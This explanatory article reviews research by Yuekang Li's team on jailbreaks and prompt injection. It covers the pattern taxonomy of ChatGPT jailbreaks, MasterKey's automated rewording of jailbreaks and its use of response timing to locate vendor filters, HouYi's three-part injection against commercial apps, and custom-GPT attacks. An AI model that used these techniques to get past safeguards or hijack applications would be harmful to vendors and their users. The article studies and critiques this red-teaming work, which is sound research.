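# Yuekang Li's research on how easily language model safeguards fail

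## Who Yuekang Li is, and the software-testing approach behind the studies

Yuekang Li is a software-testing researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. In 2023 and 2024, Li, Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and a changing group of co-authors measured how often people could get past the safeguards on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They studied two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer's policy forbids. Prompt injection is an input that makes an application's model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The success rates they reported apply to models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The team took its approach from the older field of automated bug-finding in ordinary software, and this explains much about what the studies measured and what they left out.

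### Li's background and part in the work

Li took both degrees at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and finished the doctorate in 2020. According to Li's homepage, Li then held a research post at a laboratory that NTU shares with the company Continental, and moved to UNSW in August 2023. Li's constant interest has been fuzzing, a form of automated testing explained below. When Li arrived, UNSW wrote in *CSE welcomes Dr Yuekang Li* (2023) that Li's techniques had helped companies and open-source projects find hundreds of bugs, and that one of Li's fuzzing tools had won a competition and 11,337 US dollars from Google. UNSW now lists Li as a Senior Lecturer with a national research grant for a project on explainable fuzz testing.

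The language model work began in May 2023 with *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, in which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks already circulating online and counted how often they worked. They filed the preprint under software engineering, not security. A workshop version, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, followed in July 2024. In June 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues turned to commercial products built on language models, which they attacked with a tool called HouYi (*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, 2023). Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) then automated the writing of jailbreaks in *MASTERKEY* and tried them on several companies' chatbots.

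Two papers from 2024 complete the set. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, compared nine attack techniques and seven defences on three models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked for tokens, the chunks of text a model reads, that make models misbehave by accident. (The Li who leads that paper is Yuxi Li, a different person.)

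| Study | First appeared | Venue | Yuekang Li's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT jailbreaks | May 2023 | Preprint; SEA4DQ workshop, 2024 | 4th of 10 |
| Liu and colleagues, HouYi | June 2023 | Preprint | 3rd of 11 |
| Deng and colleagues, MasterKey | 2023 | NDSS 2024, a security conference | 3rd of 9, corresponding author |
| Xu and colleagues, attacks and defences | 2024 | Findings of ACL 2024, a language-processing venue | 4th of 5 |
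| Li and colleagues, glitch tokens | 2024 | Proceedings of the ACM on Software Engineering | 8th of 10 |

These are team findings, and Liu and Deng are usually the lead authors. On a personal homepage, Liu marks both names with asterisks on all three 2023 papers. The author lists do not show who designed which experiment or who judged the answers. Li's own opinions about AI safety are also hard to find, as Li's homepage lists only posts, degrees and research interests. Li's views are known mainly through joint papers, so it would be a mistake to attribute any single argument in them to Li in particular.

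### The safeguards, and two ways around them

A chatbot's first safeguard is alignment training, in which the developer trains the model further after the main training run, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. The refusals become part of the model's learned behaviour, so there is no list of rules for an outsider to read. A vendor filter is a check outside the model that blocks forbidden inputs or outputs. Deng and colleagues treated commercial chatbots as having just two parts, a generator (the model) and a moderator (the filter), because the vendors disclosed so little about the actual design.

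In an LLM-integrated application, another company builds a product on the model and writes instructions with a gap for the user's text. The product fills the gap, sends the combined text to the model, and may reformat the reply or act on it. The company's design choices, such as what format it accepts or how many steps it splits a task into, can obstruct an attacker, sometimes even when nobody meant them as security. Developers can also add defences, which are half the subject of the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

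Jailbreaks and prompt injection break rules set by different people. Getting an email-writing assistant to name the capital of the United States is prompt injection, because the assistant has stopped doing its assigned job. No content policy forbids the answer, so a filter for harmful text would not be designed to stop it. If someone persuades a standalone chatbot to explain how to run a scam, that is a jailbreak, and there is no third party's application to hijack.

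The papers draw this distinction less clearly. In May 2023 Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking as a process that "employs prompt injection" to get around safety features, which makes jailbreaking a use of prompt injection. That is defensible if "prompt injection" means any manipulative input. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about defences, because better refusal training does little for an application that cannot distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

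### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing is automated software testing that generates many inputs and uses feedback from the program to choose the next ones. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping some of its bytes, then runs the program on each variant. If a variant makes the program execute code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it discards the variant.

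The loop also needs an oracle, the testers' word for whatever decides whether a run passed or failed. For most fuzzing, an oracle takes almost no effort to build, because the fuzzer can treat a crash or hang as a failure and save the input that caused it.

Feedback makes the method fast, as an example from one of Li's early papers shows. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that crashes only when the input is the word "MAZE". If the program checks one letter at a time, a fuzzer that guesses the M detects that new code has run, keeps that input and starts on the A. Each letter is one byte with 2^8 = 256 possible values, so the fuzzer needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs. If the program instead compares the whole word in a single step, a correct M reaches no new code, so the fuzzer discards that input and has to guess all four letters at once. That can take 2^32 runs,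 or about 4.3 billion.

Steelix dealt with this by giving the fuzzer a count of how many consecutive bytes, from either end, had matched so far. With it the team found nine new bugs and one officially catalogued vulnerability in real programs. Two years later, *Cerebro* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) turned to scheduling, or choosing which seed to mutate next and how many variants to make from it. Cerebro scored each seed partly by how much complex code lay unexplored near the path the seed had taken through the program. If other seeds had already reached that code, the score fell and the fuzzer spent less effort there. The team reported 14 previously unknown bugs, all since fixed.

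Both tools are "greybox" fuzzers, which collect limited information about a program's internals as it runs. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, and in both papers Li and the co-authors rated it less effective at finding bugs.

### What carries over to language models

The team could only test the commercial chatbots as black boxes. Some of the fuzzing loop still applies. Existing jailbreaks can serve as seeds, and Deng and colleagues started with 85. Flipping random bytes in a paragraph of English mostly produces garbage, so MasterKey mutated each prompt by having a language model reword it while keeping its meaning.

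Code coverage, a count of the lines of code that tests reach, is no use for testing a language model, because the model runs essentially the same code whatever the input.

The bigger loss is the oracle, the means of telling whether a test has failed. A chatbot doesn't crash when it gives a forbidden answer, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it. In the May 2023 study, Liu and colleagues evaluated the results of 31,200 queries by hand (5 questions in each of 8 forbidden categories, 78 jailbreaks, 5 repeats, 2 models). Deng and colleagues reviewed 68,000 results by hand for the first experiment in MasterKey.

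Judging responses by hand also doesn't settle what counts as success. Deng and colleagues checked whether the chatbot tried to answer, but not whether the answer was correct. This is a fair way to test for refusals but a poor measure of danger, because a confident but useless answer scores the same as a working one.

HouYi used another language model, rather than a human reader, to judge each attempt. This is much faster, but any misjudgement influences the next attempt. Some results are hard to judge from outside. For example, when an application seems to print its owner's hidden instructions, the model may have made them up, so Liu and colleagues checked with the vendors. In their pilot tests, they also discounted some apparent successes in which a general chatbot had answered a general question, since it is meant to do that.

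The glitch token study shows that testing is much easier with a proper oracle. Li and colleagues asked models to repeat a string, spell it out and count its characters. Each task has one right answer, so a script could check the responses, and the team worked through vocabularies totalling 182,517 tokens. Nobody has an equally mechanical test for whether a paragraph is harmful.

MasterKey and HouYi are the two papers that borrow a feedback loop. MasterKey gave each candidate jailbreak a reward:

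Reward = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the candidate succeeded against target i and 0 if it failed. The team then used both good and bad candidates to train the model that wrote them. This differs from ordinary fuzzing, where feedback changes the stock of seeds but leaves the method of mutating them mostly unchanged. HouYi is closer to ordinary fuzzing. After a failure it changes the input and tries again, and after a success it keeps what worked and moves to a new objective.

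HouYi and MasterKey both use coarse feedback. HouYi's published update rule depends on a yes-or-no verdict, so a near miss gets the same result as a hopeless attempt, roughly as it does for the fuzzer facing the whole-word "MAZE" check. MasterKey's reward has more gradations, but only because it adds up several yes-or-no results. The May 2023 study and the comparison by Xu and colleagues are instead meant to catalogue attacks, run them and count the results.

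MasterKey and HouYi count as "fuzzing" if the word is used broadly to mean automated program testing. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, notes that many people now use it that way. GPTFuzzer, the explicit jailbreak fuzzer in this literature, is by other authors. *AutoJailbreak* (2024), a study of how jailbreak attacks and defences depend on one another, cites both GPTFuzzer and a similar tool, FuzzLLM.

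### Two ways to count success

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can work at noon and fail a minute later. Liu and colleagues left the randomness setting at its default and ran every combination five times. Repetition makes the results steadier, but it also means there are two quite different percentages to report:

Per-attempt success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

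At-least-once success rate = questions (or targets) with at least one success ÷ all questions (or targets)

In a hypothetical test, a tester tries 10 forbidden questions 20 times each, and 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, a per-attempt rate of 4%. The at-least-once rate, the share of questions that succeed at least once, is 80% if the successes fall on eight different questions but 10% if they all fall on the same one. The same per-attempt rate can therefore come from a safeguard that eventually fails on most questions or from one that fails on only one.

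The at-least-once rate also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 4%, that is about 56% after 20 attempts and 98% after 100. Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers these figures for the same average p because extra attempts on hard questions add little. Still, an at-least-once rate means little without the number of attempts. An attacker who loses nothing by retrying should care about this rate. The per-attempt rate is closer to what a vendor needs to estimate how many attack messages get through, provided the tester's mix of attacks resembles the real one, which is a big assumption.

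The papers do not all measure success in the same unit. Deng and colleagues report a per-attempt "query success rate", Q = S/T, where S is the number of successful queries and T is the total. Their second measure is J = G/P, where P is the number of jailbreak prompts their system generated and G is the number that worked at least once. J therefore measures how good the generator was, not how many forbidden questions got an answer. HouYi's headline figure counts applications.

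## How well chatbots' trained refusals and vendor filters held in 2023

In tests from spring 2023, publicly available jailbreaks worked most of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. By July, largely the same research team was reporting much lower success rates on ChatGPT itself, and rates below 1% on rival chatbots from Google and Microsoft. The spring and July papers both contain numerical errors or inconsistencies, some of which affect the main results.

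### The May 2023 study

Liu and colleagues took their 78 jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected them, so their results apply to attackers who copy known jailbreaks. Three of them sorted the jailbreaks into three types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. Within these types they found ten patterns: character role play, assumed responsibility, research experiment, text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution, translation, superior model, sudo mode and simulate jailbreaking. A jailbreak could fit several patterns, and 76 of the 78 involved pretending.

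The study's 31,200 queries combined these jailbreaks with 40 questions about eight uses that OpenAI's policy banned. For comparison, the team also sent GPT-4 each of the 40 questions five times without a jailbreak.

GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 74.6% of the queries with a jailbreak and 29.0% of the plain ones. Both figures are misleading, because GPT-4 answered every question about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had banned these uses on paper but did not restrict them in practice. (One of the campaigning questions simply asked how best to target young voters.) Nobody can get past a safeguard that isn't there, so it makes more sense to leave the two categories out:

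GPT-4, plain questions: 8 ÷ 150 = 5.3%

GPT-4, with a jailbreak: 7,738 ÷ 11,700 = 66.1%

The correction lowers both rates but makes jailbreaks look more powerful, because they multiply GPT-4's rate by about 12 instead of 2.6. GPT-3.5's rate with a jailbreak falls from 87.2% to 82.9%.

The paper's text gives GPT-4's average jailbreak success rate as 87.20%, but its tables show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5, so the error hides a real difference between the models. The text also says GPT-4 blocked 15.5% of jailbreak attempts. This is the average drop from GPT-3.5's successes across all eight categories, including two where neither model refused anything. Across the other six, the average drop is 20.7%, and for harmful content it is 38.4%.

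GPT-4's trained refusals worked fairly well against people who just asked, but badly against people who pasted in a jailbreak first. Each of the 40 questions got a forbidden answer at least once, which is not surprising given 780 attempts per question.

The ranking of the ten patterns is less reliable. Simulate jailbreaking had the highest success rate, at 93.5%, and program execution the lowest, at 69.0%. But the 93.5% comes from 400 attempts, as many as one or two jailbreaks would generate, while character role play's 87.4% comes from 14,000. These rates also include the two unrestricted categories.

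### MasterKey's measurements

Deng and colleagues released the first version of MasterKey in July 2023. They tested the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They first compared the vendors' policies and asked the chatbots plain questions in ten categories. They kept the four in which every vendor enforced a ban: illegal activity, harmful content, privacy violations and adult content. They then tried 85 existing jailbreaks, replacing names such as "ChatGPT" with the name of the chatbot they were testing.

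In a second experiment, they trained an open model, Vicuna-13B, to reword jailbreaks, and had it write ten variants of each of the 85. They compared these with variants that GPT-4 wrote without special training. The figures below are per-attempt success rates, averaged over the four categories.

| Chatbot | Existing jailbreaks | Reworded by GPT-4 | Reworded by MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
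| GPT-3.5 | 21.12% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.13% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.40% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.63% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.58% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.58% is a mean across four chatbots, none of which had a rate close to it. GPT-3.5's rate was much higher, and the other three averaged 14.2%.

Existing jailbreaks barely worked on Bard and Bing Chat, probably in large part because people had written them for ChatGPT. In MasterKey's tests, both chatbots failed about as often as GPT-4 once the attacks had been adapted, so it is doubtful that their safeguards were much better. Vicuna-13B managed only 1.4% without the extra training, so the training clearly helped. But the team also taught MasterKey to disguise text from keyword filters, and the table does not show how much of the gain on Bard and Bing Chat came from that.

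Only 26.05% of the new jailbreaks succeeded at least once. If that figure and the 21.58% success rate cover the same attempts, those jailbreaks worked about 83% of the time.

The first experiment also has an unexplained mismatch. Five questions, 85 jailbreaks and ten rounds should give 4,250 attempts for each category on each chatbot. But the paper lists 400 successes in one cell as 23.53%, which implies 1,700 attempts, as do the other 15 cells. The final version, which Deng and colleagues published in 2024, repeats these figures. Either the team made fewer attempts than it reported or the true success rates are 40% of those reported, at about 8.4% for GPT-3.5 and 2.9% for GPT-4. The chatbots rank in the same order either way.

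### Why the two studies disagree

The studies have four categories and two models in common, and the gap between them is large.

| Category | GPT-3.5, May study | GPT-3.5, MasterKey | GPT-4, May study | GPT-4, MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 23.5% | 69.4% | 7.7% |
| Harmful content | 73.4% | 14.3% | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Privacy violations | 86.4% | 24.9% | 70.1% | 9.7% |
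| Illegal activity | 86.3% | 21.8% | 69.6% | 6.8% |
| All four | 82.6% | 21.12% | 63.6% | 7.13% |

If the lower rates for MasterKey are correct, the gap is even wider. The choice of jailbreaks explains little of it, since MasterKey took its jailbreaks from the May paper and online collections. If its 85 jailbreaks included all 78 from May and the other seven never worked, GPT-3.5's rate would have dropped only from 82.6% to 75.8%.

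OpenAI may have patched its models against known jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues wrote in May that it had begun to ban older ones. They tested several versions of a well-known role-play jailbreak, and the oldest succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and the newest in all 200. Excluding the two unrestricted categories, the oldest succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts and the newest in all 150. By July, Deng and colleagues had noted that many of their 85 jailbreaks no longer worked on newer versions. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), by a different team, reported that ChatGPT now recognised an attack from an earlier paper, and suggested that an update had probably fixed the weakness.

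The May study appears to have used OpenAI's programming interface, which lets developers send text straight to a model, whereas Deng and colleagues tested the chatbot services, where a vendor can add its own filters and instructions. The figures for Bing Chat suggest that such additions can make jailbreaks much less likely to work. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, according to a press report the team cites, yet existing jailbreaks worked on it less than a tenth as often as on GPT-4 in ChatGPT.

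Different questions are a weaker explanation. Each study used only five questions per category, so a few hard ones could shift a rate, but at least one adult-content question appears word for word in both papers. Harmful content also has the lowest rate in every column of the table, and privacy violations the highest. This consistent ranking looks more like the result of something that lowered all the rates than of a new set of questions.

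Stricter judging would also lower both teams' success rates. Both teams read the answers by hand and described nearly the same criterion, but neither reported how often its judges agreed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. It tested eight kinds of attack on three open models and scored the answers in three ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers counted as successes by the first method had only translated the request back into English. Two groups of human judges with similar instructions should differ much less than this.

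Patching and the move to the public chatbot seem the most likely causes. The two studies cannot separate their effects, but a test that sent the same jailbreaks through both routes on the same day might have done so.

### Where the filters sat

Bard and Bing Chat refused without giving reasons, so Deng and colleagues tried to work out from response times how the vendors' filters operated. They adapted an attack on databases in which the attacker learns hidden facts from how long the database takes to reply. A chatbot writes one token after another, so a longer answer should take more time. The team confirmed this for all four chatbots, with correlations between length and time ranging from 0.47 for Bing Chat to 0.84 for GPT-4.

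They then paired a harmless question with a forbidden one. The order matters because different filters would stop the reply at different points:

- A filter on the input would refuse almost at once in either order.
- A filter on the finished output would refuse only after the full writing time in either order.
- A filter that checks the text during writing would refuse late if the forbidden question came second, and early if it came first.

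The results fit the third case. For an answer of about 200 tokens, Bard normally took 10.5 seconds. It took 10.1 seconds with the forbidden question second and 1.3 seconds with it first. Bing Chat normally took 20.2 seconds, compared with 21.6 seconds with the forbidden question second and 4.9 seconds with it first. With the forbidden question first, the early stop was highly significant at all four lengths on both chatbots.

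When the forbidden question came second, reply times also differed significantly from normal in three of the eight comparisons. But in all three the replies came later than normal, whereas an input filter would have made them come sooner. The chatbots also answered a yes-or-no question that mentioned a forbidden topic, which is further evidence against a simple input filter.

The evidence is therefore strong that something checked the output as the chatbot wrote it. It is less clear that this was always a separate filter, because a model that declined the first question on its own would also finish early.

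Deng and colleagues also concluded that the filters matched keywords. They asked the chatbots to place a forbidden word at a chosen point in the reply, and expected a keyword filter to stop the writing there. The stopping time should then equal the normal time for writing that much text. It differed significantly in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper nevertheless averaged the eight p-values, got 0.07 and called the difference insignificant. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

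Averaging p-values is not a valid way to combine tests, and here one value, 0.56, accounts for nearly all of the average. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, gives a p-value below one in a million. Even if the combined result had been insignificant, it would not have shown that the times were equal.

The chatbots stopped later when the forbidden word appeared later, so the filters responded to something near it. But a filter that judged meaning as the text appeared could produce the same pattern. Bing Chat stopped 1.5 to 2.5 seconds later than the keyword theory predicts, and the team expected filters that judge meaning to need extra time. The attacks that disguised forbidden words and got through are better evidence of keyword matching, though the team did not test the disguise separately from the rest of the attack.

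### Did the answers help anyone?

Neither the May study nor MasterKey checked whether forbidden answers were correct or useful, although Liu and colleagues noticed that some jailbreaks made the model give irrelevant answers.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made this objection to the whole field and offered a replacement measure. A language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

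Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If a vague answer rates 2 for specific and 3 for convincing, those ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.5, and the answer scores their average, 0.375. A yes-or-no count would treat the same answer as a full success.

Souly and colleagues checked the measure against five human raters on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored responses 0.012 higher than the humans did on average. An automated judge that checked only whether the model had refused scored them 0.354 higher. This judge is the closest match to the method of the 2023 studies, but those studies used human judges, so subtracting 0.354 from their rates would be wrong.

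Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the gap. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make models less capable. These jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions and worsened the answers of a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome.

Some of their criticism fits the two 2023 studies poorly. They list both among papers claiming success rates near 100%, but the averages were 74.6% for GPT-4 in May and 21.58% for MasterKey. They also object that a MasterKey question about classified nuclear weapons information is unanswerable, but it belongs to a national security category that was not among the four used to calculate the published rates.

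Their new test set kept only three of the May study's 40 questions and three from MasterKey. That doesn't necessarily mean the other questions were poor, because the screening also removed near-duplicates from other collections and any question that even one of nine models would answer. They discarded whole categories that models nearly always answered, including the two that GPT-4 never refused in May and a third, unlicensed professional advice. Dropping that third category from the May results as well leaves GPT-4's rate with a jailbreak almost unchanged, at 66.2%.

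The objection therefore does little to weaken the 2023 figures as a measure of refusals, but they probably overstate how often an attacker got real help. An attacker who kept trying different jailbreaks could make up much of the difference. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most scored poorly, but picking the best one for each question gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99.

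## Prompt injection in commercial applications, and how vendors were told

In June 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether the design of commercial applications protected them from prompt injection. Attacks published by others mostly failed, but the team's own tool, HouYi, succeeded against 31 of 36 applications.

### Why the known attacks failed

The team began with a pilot on ten applications from SuperTools, an online directory of AI products. The team chose two chatbots, two writing assistants, two code assistants, two business analysis tools and two creative text generators. It tried three kinds of attack: adding a command to the input, breaking up the text with formatting characters, and telling the model to disregard its instructions. Each attack carried a request to print a set phrase, name the capital of the United States or repeat the hidden instructions.

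That makes 90 combinations of application, attack and request, and the results table shows successes in 13. Twelve came from the two chatbots, which answered simple questions as their makers intended. The other came from a web-design assistant that put the set phrase into web page code. Liu and colleagues considered this weak evidence because writing such code was the assistant's job. No attempt to extract hidden instructions succeeded. The paper's text counts partial successes on two applications, but the table shows them on three.

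One of the three reasons the team gave for the failures was that some applications treated the input as data. For example, a product the paper calls DecisionAI lists the pros and cons of a decision the user is considering. When the team typed in a command, DecisionAI reworded it and analysed it as if it were a decision.

Strict output formats also blocked some attacks. The web-design assistant could display only certain kinds of output, and an attack that had failed could work once the team asked for the answer in the right format. The model had apparently followed the injected instructions the first time, but the application had not displayed its answer.

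Finally, several applications split their work into steps, each with a time limit. A hijacked reply that took too long to write never appeared.

### The analogy with SQL injection

HouYi's central idea comes from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command without checking it, an attacker can type characters that end the data field early. The database then reads the rest of the input as part of the command.

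HouYi tries to do the same to a language model with an input in three parts: ordinary-looking text, a separator that makes the application's task seem finished, and the attacker's request. To fit the parts to the target, it first uses another language model to work out what the application does and what format it expects.

The analogy with SQL injection describes the failure well, because in both cases the system treats data as a command, but it is a poor guide to the remedy. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL has a formal grammar, and a programmer can use a parameterised query to send the command and the data to the database separately, so that no input can become a command.

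A language model receives instructions and data as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the data or train the model to prioritise its owner's instructions, but nothing guarantees that the model will keep instructions and data separate. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) makes a similar point about agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an AI agent loads for particular tasks. Ordinary injection attacks exploit software that fails to keep code and data apart, but agent skills have no defined boundary between the two.

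HouYi's results also show the limits of the analogy with SQL injection. The team tested three cut-down versions of the tool, each with only one type of separator. The version closest to SQL injection, which relied on formatting characters, found the fewest vulnerable applications. The version that found the most used ordinary sentences suited to the application's task. The third, which switched languages partway through, succeeded against an application that the other two missed. In SQL, the right closing character always ends the field, whereas a separator only makes a language model more likely to treat the next words as a new request.

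### What the 86.1% figure measures

For the main test, Liu and colleagues added 26 applications to the original ten. They used HouYi to attempt five tasks on each: revealing the hidden instructions, writing a sorting program, adding a set word to a reply, writing a promotional email and asking users their ages. They allowed five attempts at each task and called an application vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Of the 36 applications, 31 (86.1%) were vulnerable.

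The rule sounds lenient, but the results table shows that a much stricter one would have made only a modest difference.

| Standard | Applications | Share of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success on any task | 31 | 86.1% |
| Success on every recorded attempt | 27 | 75.0% |
| Apparent leak of hidden instructions | 13 | 36.1% |
| Confirmation from the vendor | 10 | 27.8% |

HouYi improved on the older attacks. It succeeded on eight of the ten pilot applications, including six of the eight that were not chatbots.

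The standard for a successful attack is more open to question. The 31 applications counted as successfully attacked include both chatbots from the pilot, where the team had dismissed similar results. A general chatbot that writes a sorting program or an email on request has hardly been hijacked. Leaving those two out gives 29 of 34, or 85.3%, so they barely change the overall success rate. But the same doubt applies to several other applications, such as one presented as a friendly companion.

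Leaked instructions are better evidence, because no vendor intends its product to print them. In the HouYi study, Liu and colleagues recorded leaks from only 13 applications and marked this task "non-applicable" for the other 18 vulnerable ones, explaining that some products have no conventional hidden prompt. That is plausible for a chatbot that answers from uploaded documents but less so for an email-writing assistant, so some of these entries may be failed attempts to extract a prompt.

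Nine of the ten vendor confirmations were for the 13 applications with leaks, and one was for the other 18. Vendors may care more about leaked instructions than about a stranger using their product to write code. Or the team may have pressed harder for answers about leaks, because it needed vendors to say whether the leaked text was genuine. Vendors have not confirmed the other four leaks.

The sample was also small and came from one directory. Even if the team had picked the 36 at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 94%.

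### The applications that resisted

According to Liu and colleagues, three of the five resistant applications used specialised models instead of general-purpose ones. The fourth parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it, and the fifth combined a language model with a text-to-speech system. None of the five seems to have simply passed the user's text to a general-purpose model and displayed the reply.

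This is a reasonable guess about what protects an application, but the team did not test it. They proposed their explanations after seeing the results, and they could not see inside most of the products. Extra processing does not guarantee protection, since DecisionAI also worked in several steps and withstood the pilot, but HouYi still succeeded against it.

### Who stood to lose

Liu and colleagues tested only attacks by the application's own user, excluding those delivered through web pages or documents that the application might read. The main victim was therefore the vendor, which could have its instructions exposed or pay for a stranger's computing. Even in the tests that involved writing spam or collecting ages, the output went back to the user who had asked for it. Liu and colleagues stress that Notion, a note-taking and workspace product, had more than 20 million users, but their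 tests did not show that one user could harm another.

Attacks by third parties can do more damage. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's system will approve it. AI agents have increased the opportunities for such attacks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or 12.5%, relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions.

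In one of two cases illustrating the vendor's losses, the team extracted the hidden instructions from Writesonic, a writing assistant, and used them to build a copy that gave strikingly similar answers. The paper's only example question is about the capital of the United States, which almost any chatbot would answer the same way. Writesonic also confirmed that the leak was real, which is much stronger evidence.

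The other case was Parea, a free tool that improved people's prompts. The team estimated that abuse could cost its developers 259.20 US dollars a day:

90,000 tokens per minute × 1,440 minutes × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens = $259.20

The 90,000 comes from OpenAI's usage limit, so the calculation assumes that attackers use Parea at full capacity all day and that nobody at the company notices. At 1% of capacity, the loss would be $2.59 a day. The paper also warns of losses in the millions of dollars across all the vendors. At Parea's maximum rate, all 31 vulnerable applications would have to run nonstop for a year to lose about $2.9 million.

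### Pandora and custom GPTs

An application's features can also help its creator obtain banned content. In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and reference files. When someone asks a question, the system can look up relevant passages in the files and add them to the model's input. The team built four custom GPTs, one for each category of banned content in MasterKey, and gave them harmful reference documents. This was a jailbreak rather than prompt injection, because the attacker owned the application and wrote its instructions.

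The custom GPTs produced banned content in 64.3% of tests with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% for plain questions to ChatGPT. The paper gives the number of rounds as five in one place and ten in another, so each average is based on either 200 or 400 tests.

Plain questions are an easy baseline to beat, and the team did not also test known jailbreaks, although MasterKey's had reached success rates of 43.7% on GPT-3.5 and 14.5% on GPT-4 the year before. Deng and colleagues did judge Pandora's answers more strictly than MasterKey's, requiring them to be relevant and detailed. But the attacker had already supplied much of that detail in the documents, so a success does not mean the model revealed anything new.

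The higher figure also matters less than it seems, because custom GPTs used GPT-3.5 only while their creators were building them and GPT-4 after release. Anyone using a harmful custom GPT published by someone else would have faced the 34.8% rate.

### What the teams told vendors, and what they published

The papers handled disclosure differently. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the results of *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* to the models' developers, as the MasterKey team had done with theirs. The May 2023 study of ChatGPT does not mention telling OpenAI. Its ethics note covers the welfare of the people who read the answers, who received content warnings and an offer of counselling.

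| Study | Whom the team told | Replies reported | Withheld | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT jailbreaks | Nobody mentioned | None | Nothing stated | 78 jailbreaks already online; full results |
| Liu and colleagues, HouYi | All the vendors | 10 confirmations | 33 product names | Attack examples; one product's hidden instructions; source code |
| Deng and colleagues, MasterKey | The chatbots' developers | None quoted | New jailbreaks; training data | One working example; guidance on training the tool |
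| Deng and colleagues, Pandora | Recipients not named | None | Nothing stated | Sample instructions; demonstration videos |
| Xu and colleagues, attacks and defences | The models' developers | None quoted | Parts of harmful answers | Datasets; test framework |

HouYi has the fullest record of contact with vendors. Liu and colleagues named only the products whose vendors had acknowledged the weakness and agreed to be identified: Notion, Parea and Writesonic. Parea replied that it already knew about prompt injection and was working on it. An unnamed vendor planned to add protection soon and asked the team for advice.

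Neither reply shows that a fix followed, and the paper reports no retest. Liu and colleagues expected some of the attacks to stop working as vendors added protection or the underlying models changed. If an attack later failed, that alone would not show which change was responsible. The MasterKey paper mentions continuing work with the chatbots' developers on defences but reports no results.

The teams did not always hold back much. Deng and colleagues declined to release the exact prompts that worked, but printed one as a demonstration. The HouYi paper reproduces Writesonic's hidden instructions at length, though it states that the team disclosed no such material without authorisation. The HouYi source code is on GitHub, with a note that people can use it on real applications if they write the code to connect it. The open-source project index ecosyste.ms dates the repository to August 2023,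 two months after the paper.

### Why a model fix is not a patch

Responsible disclosure means telling the affected vendor about a weakness before publishing details that others could misuse. It works best when the vendor can remove the weakness. In ordinary software, a developer fixes the faulty code and reruns the input that exposed the bug. If the fix works, everyone who installs the update is safe from that bug.

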